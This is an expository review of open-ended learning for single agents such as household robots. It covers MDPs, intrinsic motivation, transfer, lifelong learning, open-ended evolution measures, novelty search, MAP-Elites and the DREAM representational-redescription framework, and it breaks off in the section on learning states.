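# Open-ended learning in individual agents: definitions, fixed state and action spaces, and evidence of transfer

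## Tasks, states, actions and transfer in a learning agent

Open-ended learning is the ability of a single agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to keep acquiring new behaviour with no fixed final task. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics took the idea from open-ended evolution, in which an evolving population keeps producing new and adapted life forms, and applied it to one individual. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term in 2022 and found very few attempts to define it.

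A household robot illustrates most of what these researchers disagree about. A company might sell a robot with wheels, a camera and a single arm to vacuum floors and put toys back in their box. Its owner might then ask it to water the houseplants, a job that nobody at the company ever considered. Real products struggle even with a single well-defined task. Floor-cleaning robots have sold by the million, and engineers have spent years tuning them, but Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues note in *DREAM Architecture* (2020) that a significant number of owners stop using them because the robot's behaviour does not suit their home.

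### What a task consists of, and who supplies it

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, and picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward. The state space is the set of all possible states, and the action space is the set of all available actions. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

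A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions: for each state, it gives a probability to every action. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error, so that the expected total of future rewards grows. That total normally gives less weight to later rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A robot that waters the plants in twenty steps therefore scores higher than one that takes two hundred.

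People specify most of a learning problem by hand. For example, Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, trained a wheeled robot called Xavier to drive up to a marker in a laboratory. The state consisted of 46 numbers: 24 sonar distances, 10 laser distances and 12 values for the direction of the marker. Every three seconds, Xavier chose one of seven actions, from sharp turns to driving straight ahead. The reward was 100 for reaching the marker, −100 for losing sight of it and 0 otherwise. One pre-written routine tracked the marker, and another steered around obstacles regardless of the action the policy chose. The physical laboratory determined the transitions between states, and Xavier had to learn only the policy.

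Xavier learned the task in less than ten minutes of driving, using Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. When a run ends, the method works backwards through it and moves each estimate towards the discount factor γ times the value of what followed. Thrun set γ to 0.9, so the last action of a successful run is worth 100 and the first action of an eleven-step run, the longest Xavier made, is worth about 35. The robot's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

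If a robot built this way is given the watering can, each hand-made part becomes an obstacle. If the state space records only distances and the positions of toys, a full can and an empty one fall under the same state, and a policy that acts on the current state alone must treat them alike, however long the robot practises. If the actions are "drive", "grasp" and "release", the robot can carry the can to the plant but cannot tilt it. It also gets no reward for damp soil, because nobody defined one. Doncieux and colleagues conclude more generally that a designer who does not know the task cannot define a suitable MDP for it in advance.

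One solution is to let the robot work with raw camera images and motor commands, which leave out very little, but it must then search a vast space. Doncieux and colleagues point out that an arm moving at random will only rarely touch an object, so the robot collects almost no experience worth learning from.

### Goals, curiosity and reusable skills

Goal-conditioned learning avoids the waste of a separate policy for each chore by making the goal an input. The policy chooses an action based on both the situation and the goal, and the reward depends on the goal too. A single policy can then serve "toy in the box" and "can on the shelf", but it works only for goals that its goal space can express. If goals are positions of objects, "the soil is damp" cannot be a goal.

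An agent can get its goals from a person or the environment, or it can generate its own. Researchers call agents that generate their own goals autotelic. According to Sigaud and colleagues, autotelic agents usually widen their range of goals by drawing on those they have already achieved, and they learn most efficiently at the edge of what they can currently do. An autotelic agent is not necessarily open-ended, since it may keep sampling goals from the same limited set forever.

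An agent with no assigned task needs something else to drive its practice. Psychologists use the term intrinsic motivation for the drive to do something for its own sake, as in play or curiosity, and machine-learning researchers have turned it into reward signals that do not depend on any task. Sigaud and colleagues list three classes of these signals, related to prediction, novelty and competence. Our robot might earn reward for tipping over containers because it cannot yet predict what will fall out, for reaching a situation it has never been in, or for getting better at a goal it set itself. The hope is that this early practice teaches it skills that turn out to be useful later, such as learning to pour before anyone asks it to water plants.

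An agent usually stores and reuses skills as options. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door can start wherever a door is present, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops once the door is open. Primitive actions, the lowest-level choices, count as options that last exactly one step. An agent can therefore choose among muscle-level movements and whole skills in the same way, and learn a policy over options much as it learns one over actions.

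*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave a humanoid robot a small library of skills (navigating, picking up, placing, opening drawers) and used OpenAI's GPT Astra, which takes images and text as input, to choose the next skill. The robot toured a kitchen it had never seen, then cleared away coffee bags, threw out spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer, all without further training. It can do a chore nobody scripted if some sequence of its skills completes it, but it can't pour water, because no sequence of those skills does that.

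Options learned on top of primitive actions have a similar limit, because they cannot produce a behaviour that the primitive actions rule out. Sutton and colleagues explain that every policy over options corresponds to some policy over the primitive actions, though that policy may depend on recent history as well as the present state. Options can still make a complicated behaviour far easier to find.

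### Generalisation, transfer and adaptation

The robot's success in a new situation could be evidence of quite different abilities, which the literature on open-ended learning often fails to distinguish.

Generalisation, in the narrow sense, is success on new instances of a known task, such as vacuuming a flat the robot has never been in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates from random numbers. In the standard procedure, researchers train a policy on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training on the test levels. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the average score on the training levels minus the average on the test levels. A policy that acts at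 random has a gap of about zero, so the gap means little without the test score. The robotics company Physical Intelligence says that its goal for the π0.5 model is this kind of generalisation, such as cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, rather than new skills.

Transfer is the use of knowledge from earlier tasks to solve a different one, or to learn it faster. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes differences between tasks in terms of the MDP. Tasks can differ in their states or how those states are represented, the available actions, the rewards, and the transitions. For our robot, watering plants differs from tidying toys in its reward and in the states and actions it requires. The boundary between transfer and generalisation depends partly on how a researcher defines a task, since two tasks can always be described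 as instances of a larger one. It helps to identify what changed between them, since a new floor plan is a smaller change than a new kind of goal.

The usual test for transfer keeps some tasks out of training. *Zero-WAM* (2026), for instance, trained a robot model on 43 of the 50 two-armed manipulation tasks in a benchmark and kept the other seven for testing. A success rate on held-out tasks still needs a baseline, because a high score could also mean the tasks were easy. In *MuseVLA* (2026), a robot model with extra pretraining on synthesised data succeeded in 66.7% of trials on unseen tasks, while the baseline, the same model without that pretraining, succeeded in 27.1%. With sixteen trials for each of three kinds of sensor, that works out at 32 successes out of 48 against 13. The effect is large for such a small sample. However, the unseen tasks closely resembled the training tasks, since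 they combined familiar sensors with new objects, as in finding the cloth bag with something ringing inside it.

Difficulty varies so much between tasks that even results on the training tasks can be uninformative. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on simulated chores, where it averaged 24% success on unseen tasks. On its training tasks, it succeeded every time at taking meat off a grill and never at placing cups on a holder.

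Adaptation is improvement while the agent is acting in a new situation. For example, a robot in a new flat does not know where the watering can is, but after finding two cupboards empty it should stop opening them. A policy with some memory of the current episode (one run, from a starting state to a reset) can do this without any change to its trained parameters. Kirk and colleagues therefore count such behaviour as compatible with zero-shot testing, which excludes training on the test tasks. If the designer clears the memory at each reset, the robot starts the next episode with no record of what it found.

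An agent can also adapt over a few episodes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes methods in which an outer process trains an agent on many tasks so that an inner process learns each new one quickly. In the survey's toy example, the agent must find a goal hidden somewhere on a circle around its starting point. After training on many such circles, it needs a handful of episodes, while an ordinary algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps. This speed requires additional training data, and it may not carry over to other kinds of task, because the agent has learned where goals tend to be in the tasks it trained on.

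### Learning over a lifetime

Lifelong learning, which many researchers also call continual learning, concerns an agent that meets one task after another. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that faces an endless stream of tasks, learns as it goes, builds new behaviour on old, keeps what it has learned and recovers quickly when things change.

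An agent can lose old skills as it learns new ones. A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of adjustable numbers, and training on a new task changes numbers that the old tasks relied on. This causes catastrophic forgetting. For example, after a week of practice with the watering can, the robot drops the toys. One remedy is to store old experience and train on it again alongside the new. *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* (2021) does this on the ground that a robot's time is scarcer than disk space. Practising the old tasks themselves again may not be possible. In the benchmark *LIBERO* (2023), the agent loses access to earlier tasks as soon as it moves on. How much forgetting should count against an agent is debatable. Khetarpal and colleagues observe that a person who learned tennis as a child may play badly decades later without practice,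 and nobody concludes that this person cannot learn.

Lifelong learning is the nearest relative of open-ended learning, but the two differ in their assumptions about states and actions. In *Lifelong Robot Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued that robots in complex settings can learn in reasonable time only if they carry knowledge from task to task, and they tested two methods on a mobile robot that navigated unknown rooms and fetched objects. Doncieux and colleagues read their original definition as assuming that all tasks share state and action spaces known beforehand.

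Thrun's experiments with the robot Xavier show why it was attractive to assume fixed state and action spaces. Xavier carried over networks that predicted the next sensor readings from the current ones and the chosen action. With them, it learned to reach a fixed marker in fewer than 19 episodes, against 24 without them, and a marker that moved between episodes in fewer than 25, against 35. These reductions are modest and do not count the roughly 700 episodes of data used to train the networks, though Thrun collected most of those during other experiments. The transfer was possible because the tasks shared state and action spaces. Each network took in exactly 46 numbers and predicted the same 46, so it would no longer fit if the camera changed or the robot gained a joint.

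The assumption that tasks share one state space and one action space has lasted. In LIBERO, all tasks have the same states, actions and transitions, and differ only in their starting situation and goal. Beck and colleagues report that tasks in their field commonly share states and actions. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes families of tasks that share an action space but have different state spaces because they involve different objects. Descriptions of individual objects carry over between these tasks. Open-ended learning calls the whole assumption into question. Doncieux and colleagues reject it because they consider a single state space and a single action space a strong limitation on what a robot can adapt to.

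Researchers hold four main views of what open-ended learning requires. Doncieux and colleagues think the agent must build new states and actions out of the ones it has, a process they call representational redescription. Sigaud and colleagues think the core is a process that never stops producing things an observer judges to be new. A third view is that the learner must keep gaining useful information, and a fourth is that a vast space of tasks is enough, even with fixed state and action spaces. Researchers disagree over whether novelty counts if it serves no purpose, whether fixed state and action spaces limit what an agent can learn, and whether existing agents carry knowledge to new tasks.

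## What open-ended evolution means and what carries over to a single learner

Researchers in artificial life build systems, mostly in software, that are meant to behave like living things. They took up open-ended evolution because none of their simulations kept producing novelty the way nature does. The best-known case is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Its organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set them no goal beyond surviving and copying. Parasitic programs appeared, then programs immune to them, but eventually new kinds stopped appearing and the population either stabilized or cycled.

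Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) contrasted this with the biosphere, which seems to have produced new forms throughout the four billion years of life on Earth. Tierra had variation, inheritance and selection, so these Darwinian ingredients are not enough to produce new forms indefinitely, at least at any scale researchers have simulated.

### Definitions and measures

Standish reduced the problem of open-ended evolution to asking under what conditions an evolving system will continue to produce novel forms. The new forms need not be useful by this definition, but Standish argued that a process stuck at low complexity will soon exhaust the forms available there.

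Standish therefore measured whether Tierra's programs became more complex. He estimated how much of each program determined its behaviour by checking which changes to its code left its interactions with other programs the same. He did not rely on length because a program can carry instructions that do nothing. Over a run of six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not rise. The 80-instruction ancestor scored about 70, while a later program of 397 instructions scored about 34. Standish admitted that the run was not especially long for Tierra and that real complexity might take longer to build up.

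Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, wanted to count only adaptive novelty. They gave each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype or a family of species, a counter that rose by one for each time step in which the component existed, since a component that persists is presumably useful. Diversity, D, is the number of components present at a given time, and mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by D. New activity is the sum of only the counters that have just passed a threshold, divided by D, so it tracks the arrival of new components that have lasted long enough to suggest they are adaptive.

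The threshold is there because useless things can persist by luck. For each run of a simulation, Bedau and colleagues also ran a "neutral shadow", a second population in which births and deaths happen at the same moments as in the real run, but chance picks the parents. No genotype in the shadow owes its survival to merit, so its counters show how much persistence luck alone can produce. The long-term trends in the three numbers then give three classes:

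| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive evolution | bounded | zero | zero |
| Bounded adaptive evolution | bounded | positive | bounded |
| Unbounded adaptive evolution | unbounded | positive | bounded |

Evolution in the last row counts as unbounded because total activity equals diversity times mean activity, so total activity grows without limit if diversity does.

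Bedau and colleagues found that evolution was bounded in Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, but unbounded in the fossil record. The comparison is a little uneven because they built a shadow for Echo but not for the fossils, reasoning that a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving fossils. Tierra did not reach the unbounded class either, according to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*.

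Alastair Channon's Geb, a world of simulated creatures that compete on a grid, later passed the test and qualified as unbounded. At a 2015 workshop in York, Channon said that as Geb's evolution proceeds, it becomes harder and harder to see by eye what behaviours are evolving (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016, *Open-Ended Evolution*). David Ackley raised a deeper difficulty at the same workshop, which is that the counters work only if someone decides beforehand what to count. An observer who had chosen to count single cells would miss the appearance of animals, which many in the field consider the most important kind of novelty.

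The York workshop did not agree on a definition. Taylor and colleagues loosely describe an open-ended system as one that can keep producing novel organisms rather than settling into a nearly stable state, and they conclude that there is more than one interesting kind. They also distinguish the observable signs of open-endedness from the mechanisms that might explain it. Some participants treated growing complexity as one of the signs. Channon objected that if complexity is part of the definition, nobody can ask whether open-ended evolution causes it. He also pointed out that endless adaptation can be trivial. For example, if the environment simply favours longer strings of bits, strings will keep getting longer, and each extra bit is a new adaptation.

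The York list of kinds began with the ongoing generation of "adaptive novelty". After a later workshop in Tokyo, the editors of a journal issue on the subject proposed a revised list, which begins with "interesting" new kinds of entities and interactions. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Packard, Bedau and colleagues concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective. They wanted a word like it because Arend Hintze had built a very simple system that endlessly produces new entities, all of them statistically much the same, which showed that novelty alone is too easy to achieve. They also consider adaptation too narrow a requirement, because they recognise open-endedness in systems without any evident adaptive pressure. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) still describes the relation between novelty, complexity and adaptation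 as an open question.

Tim Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) sorts novelties by how they affect an observer's initial model of a system. An exploratory novelty fits the model. An expansive novelty requires a change to the model but no new concepts, and a transformational novelty requires a new concept. The distinction also applies to learning agents, so a chess program that finds a new opening is exploring, since the rules already allowed it. Taylor notes that even a fixed model may permit so many combinations that evolution could not visit all the useful ones within the lifetime of the universe.

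### Soros and Stanley's four conditions

Definitions do not tell anyone how to build such a system. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, adopted Standish's definition and proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolving system must meet:

1. Individuals must satisfy some non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to grow and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
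2. New individuals must create new ways of satisfying that criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. The potential size and complexity of an individual must be unbounded in principle. Physical limits are unavoidable, but the representation (the code that describes a body or a brain) must not impose a ceiling.

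The list leaves out fitness in the usual sense of a score that ranks individuals. Soros and Stanley argue that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones, so a ranking may eliminate the ancestors of something important. Under a minimal criterion, an individual only has to be good enough. Soros and Stanley leave open whether the four conditions are sufficient. How strict the criterion should be is a separate question. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) treats strictness as one way to control the speed of evolution.

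Soros and Stanley tested the second condition in a simulated world called Chromaria. To reproduce, a coloured creature must travel to a spot whose colours resemble its own and plant itself there. Planted creatures stay where they are, so every new colour pattern gives later creatures somewhere new to plant. In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another, and the only usable colours were those present at the start. After 50,000 reproductions, the creatures' paths varied much more in the normal runs than in the control runs. The average variance in position was 1,273 against 380 in one world and 1,579 against 625 in another, with five runs of each version in each world.

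The large difference was to be expected, since the control removes most of the places where a creature can succeed. The measure also captures how widely behaviour spread, not whether new behaviour was still appearing at the end. The other three conditions are still supported only by argument. The fourth is also hard to meet in practice. Chromaria's creatures had controllers of up to 30,448 connections, which Soros and Stanley considered ample room for growth.

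### Novelty search

If open-ended evolution is the continual production of novelty, an algorithm can search for novelty directly. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) developed this idea into a method called novelty search. They knew that it departs from the more common view that the novelties must be adaptive.

The experimenter first chooses a way to describe behaviour and a distance between two descriptions. For a simulated robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where the robot ends up. The algorithm starts with a population of small neural networks, lets each one drive the robot, and records the result. It then gives each network a novelty score, the average distance from its behaviour x to the k most similar behaviours on record:

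ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. If the score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive. The networks with the highest scores reproduce, with random changes that can also add neurons and connections, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to decide when to stop.

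Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary evolution, which scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. Their hard maze had dead ends that led towards the goal, so a robot first had to move away from the goal to reach it. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average. Rewarding closeness solved it in 3 of 40, no better than picking parents at random (4 of 40), because it kept favouring robots stuck in the dead ends. In an easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

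This result depends on the maze being closed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could leave the maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for objective-based search. A search that keeps finding new end positions must eventually reach the goal in a closed maze, but an open maze offers endless new end positions, nearly all of them useless. The result also depends on how behaviour is described. When two robots counted as alike if they finished equally far from the goal, even in opposite corners of the maze, the success rate fell to 11 of 40. Novelty search thus solves problems without using the objective, but the experimenter's choices and the environment still have to make new behaviour likely to be useful.

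### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity algorithms select for usefulness again without letting it narrow the search. *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines their aim as a collection of behaviours that is as varied as possible, in which each performs as well as possible for its kind. A behaviour competes only with similar ones, much as animals compete most with members of their own species. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the simplest of these algorithms, MAP-Elites, using robot design as an example.

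The user picks a measure of performance, say speed, and a few features of interest, say height and weight. The algorithm divides each feature into intervals, which gives a grid with one cell for each combination, such as "tall and light". It generates some random designs, measures their speed, height and weight, and puts each in its cell, keeping only the fastest in each cell. Then it repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the design there, and measures the copy. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a slower design, the copy goes there, replacing any slower design. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.

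A slow, tall robot survives under this rule unless the search finds a faster one of the same height and weight. Its descendants may include a fast, short robot. Mouret and Clune give this as a reason why searching all the cells together can work better than searching each one separately.

MAP-Elites produces a repertoire, which makes it attractive for individual robots. Antoine Cully, Mouret and colleagues used it to evolve many ways of walking for one robot before any damage occurred. The robot could then draw on this collection to adapt its gait after it was damaged.

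A grid can hold only the kinds of variety captured by the features its user chose. If energy use isn't one of them, two robots that differ only in energy use fall into the same cell. Novelty search with local competition, an older method, instead keeps an unstructured archive that grows during the search, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) goes further in a search over language models. It describes each model by a list of skills that lengthens whenever the system adds a task, and scores the model by its distance from better-performing ones. A fixed grid would not fit because the number of dimensions keeps changing. In Taylor's terms, a fixed grid permits only exploratory novelty, while a growing list of tasks at least allows the measure of difference to expand.

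### From a population to one learner

The idea of open-endedness also applies outside biology. Packard and colleagues observe that a process can be continually creative without being evolutionary in Darwin's sense, and their special issue includes studies of patents and web services. Doncieux and colleagues apply the phrase "novel and adapted", which their sources use for life forms, to the behaviours of a single individual. They consider a behaviour adapted if it fulfils a goal.

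Evolution needs heredity, variation and selection, and each has a plausible counterpart in a single learner. Stored skills serve as heredity. A robot that knows how to pour from a jug can adapt a copy of that skill to a watering can and keep the original. If training on the watering can overwrites the jug skill, as in catastrophic forgetting, the robot has variation but poor inheritance. Selection is based on success at a goal. The population is the robot's own collection of behaviours, much like the archive in MAP-Elites.

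*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) points to the immune system as a natural precedent for selection within a lifetime. The immune system generates semi-random variants of certain molecules and multiplies those that work, so a person can come to recognise a substance that neither they nor any ancestor has met. Hamidi and Deacon think something similar may happen in the brain, where patterns of neural activity would copy themselves, vary and compete. They cite a model in which networks pass activity patterns to their neighbours according to how good a solution each pattern gives. The case for the brain is weaker than for immunity, and Hamidi and Deacon call their own proposal largely conceptual.

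The analogy fails most clearly because a single learner can run far fewer trials than a species. A species can lose millions of individuals to bad variations, but a robot that breaks its arm has no spare. Harmless trials also take time. Novelty search needed some 35,000 trials to solve one maze, which would take a physical robot more than three weeks nonstop at a minute each. Doncieux and colleagues move part of the work into "dreaming", in which the robot reanalyses recorded experience or explores a model of the world. Failures in dreaming cause no wear, but exploring a model can reveal only what the model represents correctly.

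Novelty search can work with limited memory, at least in simple problems. When Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 behaviours and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, with no significant loss of speed. Forgetting is a bigger problem for a robot with thousands of skills to maintain, because the robot loses abilities and not just records of where the search has been.

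Organisms in a population can also live in different ways at the same time. Hamidi and Deacon quote the remark that "grass does not preclude grasshoppers", so the two don't need to be ranked against each other. A robot has only one body and limited time, so an hour it uses to learn pouring is not available for learning to fold. Unlike evolution, it needs a way to choose between them.

Soros and Stanley's second condition is perhaps the hardest to carry over, because in nature new opportunities come largely from other organisms, which a robot alone in an unchanging flat doesn't have. The robot can create some opportunities for itself, for instance by learning to move a stool so it can reach a higher shelf, but most new demands will come from the people it lives with. The conditions that individuals decide for themselves and that their complexity has no limit carry over more easily. An agent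 picks its own actions by definition, and although its body does not grow, its representations might. Steen Rasmussen and Paolo Sibani distinguish two modes of evolution, optimisation and expansion. Packard and colleagues compare expansion to exploration in machine learning, but note that exploration always searches a state space of fixed size, while expansion enlarges the space. Doncieux and colleagues want a learner that can build new spaces too.

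Usefulness can be tested more clearly in a single learner than in evolution. Evolution has no stated purpose, so Bedau and colleagues had to infer adaptation from persistence and devise a shadow population to rule out luck. With a robot, one can check whether the soil is damp. A learner can also direct its variation, whereas mutations arise regardless of what would help. An agent with intrinsic motivation can practise skills it is close to mastering, and it can combine two skills as soon as it has them, which separate species mostly cannot do.

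Bedau's counters would also work for a single learner. One could count how often the learner uses each skill over months and compare the totals with those of a robot that picks its skills at random, to separate useful skills from those merely stored in memory. Ackley's difficulty would apply too, since a list of skills drawn up at the start has no entry for a kind of behaviour that nobody expected.

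## The view that an agent must build its own states and actions

A state space fixed in advance has the same weakness as a list of skills drawn up at the start. In *Open-Ended Learning*, Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues (2018) therefore define an open-ended learner as one that faces an endless series of tasks its designer did not know about and has to work out suitable states and actions for each. They call this ability representational redescription, a term from the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith.

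### Three assumptions

The framework rests on three assumptions:

1. No single pair of state and action spaces can efficiently represent every decision problem that an open-ended learner will meet, so the agent needs a separate MDP for each task.
2. The agent has to build these MDPs as the tasks arrive.
3. The agent has reinforcement-learning algorithms that can solve a task once its MDP is complete.

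The third assumption sets aside the part of the problem that reinforcement learning already handles, leaving the part Thrun did by hand for Xavier when he chose 46 numbers and seven actions. Most of the argument depends on the first assumption, particularly the word "efficiently". The claim is that a robot with one general-purpose description for everything will learn too slowly, although nobody in this debate denies that a robot can sometimes learn straight from camera images.

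Doncieux and colleagues explained the reasons more fully in their 2020 paper on the DREAM architecture. A robot can try every combination of a small set of states and actions, but with thousands of continuous variables it needs demonstrations, some form of curiosity or a great deal of data. Simplifying the states and actions can speed up one task but hide what another requires. A designer who condenses the camera image has to decide whether colour matters or only movement, whether the scene consists of separate objects, and whether those objects are rigid or can bend. The designer also has to decide whether an action sets a position, a speed or a force. A robot whose actions set positions can put a cup on a shelf, but it will struggle to wipe a window with steady pressure.

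A physical robot can run so few trials that, if it learns slowly, it can end up learning nothing. Doncieux and colleagues also point out that people do not use the same representation for every problem. The same person may think of a city as a network of streets when driving and as a list of stations when taking the underground.

### From raw signals to a watered plant

The household robot from the first section, which has to learn to water plants, starts with a raw state space, S₀, and a raw action space, A₀. S₀ contains every possible combination of its sensor and motor readings, such as camera pixels, joint angles and forces at the wrist. A₀ consists of motor commands. S₀ is a poor basis for decisions because it is enormous. It may not even be Markovian, since a single camera image does not show whether the watering can is full.

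Doncieux and colleagues define a state as a description of the robot's context that respects the constraints of its decision process. They want a state space to be Markovian, contain enough information for the policy to improve, let the robot generalise to similar situations it has not met, and have few dimensions.

Suppose the owner puts the robot next to a fern and presses a "good" button whenever it waters the plant properly. The robot then observes a reward r(t), a number that arrives at a certain time. An MDP instead requires a reward function R(s), which gives a number for each state. The robot does not know which feature of the situation earned the reward, so it has no reward function to maximise until it finds out.

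Suppose the robot has tipped the can over the pot ten times and the owner has pressed the button six times. If its states record only the position and tilt of the can, all ten attempts end in the same state, and no function of that state can give 1 for six of them and 0 for the other four. The robot has to look for a description that separates them. Perhaps the can felt heavy in the six successful attempts and light in the others. A reward function would then exist if the robot added the weight at its wrist to the state. But if all six successes also happened in the morning, the time of day would explain the rewards equally well, and the robot would have to try a full can in the evening to find out which explanation is right.

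Next, the robot needs better actions than motor commands. Doncieux and colleagues define an action by a policy π, a goal function and a time limit. The goal function is a special reward function that returns only true or false. For "tilt the can", the policy turns the wrist, the goal function is true once the spout points downwards, and the time limit might be five seconds. The action fails if the time runs out before the goal function is true. An option, as defined by Sutton and colleagues, also has a policy and a rule for stopping, but the definition does not include success or failure.

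An action's policy uses lower-level actions, so the definition of an action is recursive. The recursion ends at motor commands, which count as actions because each has a small goal, such as reaching a certain speed. Above them come actions like "grip" and "tilt", then "pour into this pot", then perhaps "water all the plants". Each level can have its own state space. "Tilt" needs joint angles, while "water all the plants" might need only a list of pots marked dry or damp. In ordinary hierarchical reinforcement learning, by contrast, the hierarchy is built on a single MDP supplied in advance.

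A motor skill generates actions. Given a starting state and a target state, it returns the action most likely to lead from one to the other:

ξ(start, target) → action

The robot can therefore use a single tilting skill to go from upright to 60 degrees or from 60 degrees back to 20, and does not have to learn every angle separately.

Representational redescription is the process of building the state and action spaces of an MDP that lets the robot solve a particular task, in a particular domain, with a particular learning method. The spaces must suit the method because a description that works for one algorithm may be useless to another. For example, Q-learning with a table of values needs a modest number of distinct states, while a neural network can take a whole image as input.

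An open-ended learning process, finally, starts from S₀, A₀ and a learning method, and builds state spaces, action spaces and motor skills. The results have to meet four requirements:

- The states help the agent to explain the rewards it observes.
- The actions let it move around the state space.
- States and actions together make the course of events as predictable as possible.
- The learning method can use them to find a policy that maximises the reward.

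For the robot, a state made up of the can's position, tilt and weight, with the actions "grip", "carry" and "tilt", would plausibly meet all four.

Building these parts one at a time is hard because each depends on the others. The robot cannot discover that tilt matters until it has tilted something, and it cannot define "tilt the can" as an action until its states include tilt. Doncieux and colleagues list the joint learning of states, actions and policy as one of eight open challenges. Another is sparse reward. A robot that sends random commands to its motors might never water a plant, and so might never observe a reward. They therefore use intrinsic motivation to drive the agent to build states, actions and skills when task rewards are not enough. Further challenges arise over a lifetime, such as noticing that the owner has stopped rewarding watering and started rewarding dusting, or finding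 old MDPs that could help with a new task.

The definition doesn't require the learner itself to keep producing new things. The tasks come from the environment, and if the owner only ever asked for watering, nothing would make the process continue after the first MDP.

### The DREAM architecture

DREAM (Deferred Restructuring of Experience in Autonomous Machines), a European research project, built working components based on the framework. In that project, Doncieux and colleagues define open-ended learning as an ability to adapt that has two features. The system can learn a task when its designer knew neither the task nor the domain, and over time it gains experience that it can transfer from one learning session to another. The second feature excludes a robot that learns each new chore from scratch, no matter how unfamiliar the chore is.

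This definition describes what the robot can do, whereas the 2018 definition describes how it does it. The two features do not include redescription, but in the paper's conclusion Doncieux and colleagues call the ability to build representations a strong requirement for achieving them.

They describe the robot's behaviour as three loops that run at different speeds. In the operational loop, the robot carries out a policy it already has, such as its usual watering round. In the learning loop, it finds a new policy using its existing states and actions, for instance when the owner moves the fern to a higher shelf. It enters the slowest loop, redescription, when its existing states or actions are inadequate, for instance when it keeps pouring from an empty can because its states leave out weight.

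Such a robot needs raw sensor data, because it cannot recover anything a designer filters out, but it cannot collect useful examples until it has learned something. Doncieux and colleagues therefore propose a system that is "asymptotically end-to-end", meaning that over time it comes to learn directly from raw sensors to raw motor commands. The robot begins with representations that the designer supplies, uses them to gather experience, and then learns new representations from the raw data. After a while it may no longer need the original ones, whereas options continue to depend on the primitive actions beneath them.

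DREAM divides the work among modules. Each takes certain knowledge as input and produces other knowledge as output, so a chain of modules can turn raw data into a finished MDP. Doncieux and colleagues also favor explicit MDPs because an engineer can inspect them to find out what the robot perceives and can do.

### Learning states

The DREAM researchers tested whether a robot can learn a useful state space by using a task in which a simulated arm presses a button on a table. The arm received camera images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers each, but five numbers are enough to describe the situation: three for the position of the hand and two for the position of the button. The reward was 1 for touching the button, −1 when the gripper left the camera's view and 0 otherwise. A random policy moved the arm to collect the images.

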